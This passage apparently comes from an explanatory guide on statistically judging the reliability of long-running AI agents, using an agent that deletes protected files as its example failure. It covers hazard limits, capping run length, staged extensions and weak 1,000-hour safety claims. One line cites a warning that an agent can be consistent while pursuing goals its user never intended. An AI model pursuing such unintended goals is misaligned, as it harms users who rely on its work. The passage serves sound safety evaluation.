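For a customer who accepts a 5% risk of a deletion by hour 100, the highest acceptable average hazard after hour 10 is (0.0513 − 0.01)/90, or 0.00046 per hour. That is about one deletion in 2,200 hours. The clean runs can't rule out an average hazard twice that high even within the first 10 hours, so they don't justify this customer's 100-hour run. The customer would need 59 clean runs of 100 hours, or a good argument that the hazard is below the limit.

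Another customer, who keeps backups, might accept a 50% risk. For that customer h* is 0.0076 per hour, more than seven times the highest average hazard that the developer's 95% limit allows in the window. The decision then depends on whether any known cause could make the hazard rise that much. To help find out, an engineer can check when context compaction first happens and when passwords expire.

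### Limiting how long a run may last

The simplest way to avoid extrapolating is to limit customers' runs to the length that evaluators have tested. The Seattle Times' *Patriot missiles tragic failure might have been averted* (1991) reports that crews usually switched the Patriot computers off briefly after several hours of operation. According to an Army memo quoted in the article, a reboot would have made the inexact calculation less likely. *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (2018) explains that engineers now schedule such restarts, which they call *rejuvenation*, to counter software ageing. Restarting an agent empties a full context window, but it doesn't repair a folder that the agent damaged at hour 3.

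The developer can raise the limit as evidence arrives. In the example with eleven modes, the one that remains after the fixes starts at hour 50, with a hazard of 0.02 per hour. Suppose the developer has tested 20-hour runs and then doubles the length to 40 hours and again to 80. The 40-hour runs show nothing because they end before the mode starts, but five supervised runs to hour 80 have a 95% chance of revealing it. If the developer had instead let 1,000 customers start 80-hour runs at once, about 450 of those runs would have failed.

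Nobody has data on runs past the old limit, so the first ones should be few and do little damage if they fail. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting early field use to tasks that need human confirmation, and blocking irreversible actions until the controls have worked in the field. A developer could let the first 80-hour runs move files to a recoverable folder but never delete them. The move would still count as a failure in the records. Blocking deletions also changes the test conditions, so the developer should watch closely again when removing the block.

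Developers should set the conditions for each extension in advance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and predictability before an agent moves from a sandboxed pilot to production. It also warns against treating these scores as sufficient, since an agent can be consistent while pursuing goals its user never intended.

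### Judging a claim about 1,000 hours

Suppose a developer claims that a 1,000-hour deployment is safe because there were no failures in 3,000 hours of testing. The claim leaves out how long each run lasted. If the 3,000 hours came from 300 runs of 10 hours or 30 runs of 100 hours, no run came close to hour 1,000, and the data can't put an upper limit on the share of runs that fail by then. If they came from three runs of 1,000 hours, the 95% upper confidence limit on that share is 63%.

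Assuming a constant hazard doesn't justify the claim either. At the limit of 0.001 failures per hour, the cumulative hazard over 1,000 hours is 1, so again as many as 63% of deployments could fail. With Littlewood and Strigini's equal-weight prior, the chance of 1,000 hours without a failure is 3,000/4,000, or 75%, and few people would call the remaining one-in-four chance of losing protected files safe.

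If the deployment consists of 100 separate 10-hour jobs, each with a fresh start, and the evidence is 300 clean 10-hour runs on similar jobs, no extrapolation is necessary. But S(10) could still be as low as 0.99, in which case the risk of at least one deletion across the 100 jobs would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of continuous 1,000-hour deployments fail, without assuming how the hazard changes over time, the developer would need 59 clean runs of that length, or 59,000 hours in total. Assuming a constant hazard would allow shorter runs but hardly reduce the total. After 300 clean runs of 10 hours, the developer could defend a much smaller claim: "We are 95% confident that at most 1% of 10-hour runs on tasks like these delete a protected file. We have no data after hour 10, so for now each run must stop there."
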